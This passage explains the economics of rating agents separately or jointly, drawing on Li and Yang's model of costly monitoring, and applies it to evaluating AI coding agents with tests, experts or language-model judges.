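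The principal must also decide whether to rate agents separately. Rating each of two agents as satisfactory or unsatisfactory gives four possible results, while giving the pair one joint rating gives only two. In *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology*, Li and Yang (2018) assume that finer ratings cost more because they require processing more performance data. They prove that one joint rating is cheaper overall than separate ratings when processing is expensive enough and its cost depends on the number of possible results.

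The single rating can be a team verdict, which rewards both agents if their combined performance is good enough, or a tournament, which rewards whichever agent did better. The result holds even if the agents' luck is independent. In that case, the informativeness principle would give a peer's output no weight, but the principle takes the available signals as given and ignores the cost of producing them.

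However, a coarser rating gives less information about each agent's effort, so the principal has to pay more to motivate the agents. In a case that Li and Yang simulate, agents dislike risk and effort costs each of them 1. Total expected pay is then 54 with separate two-way ratings, 114 with one verdict on combined performance, and 144 with a tournament between equals. The team verdict is worthwhile only if it saves at least 60 in processing costs compared with separate ratings. The tournament requires the most pay partly because there is no common shock for it to remove.

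Li and Yang cite evidence that firms with less access to information technology rely more on group evaluation. For coding agents, automated tests are cheap enough to run on every patch, so rating each agent separately should usually be better. An expert's time is much more expensive, so the only affordable rating may be to ask the expert which of two patches is better, or whether a finished feature works. If language-model judges become good enough to replace the expert, this reason for comparing agents will weaken, but the luck agents share will remain a reason.
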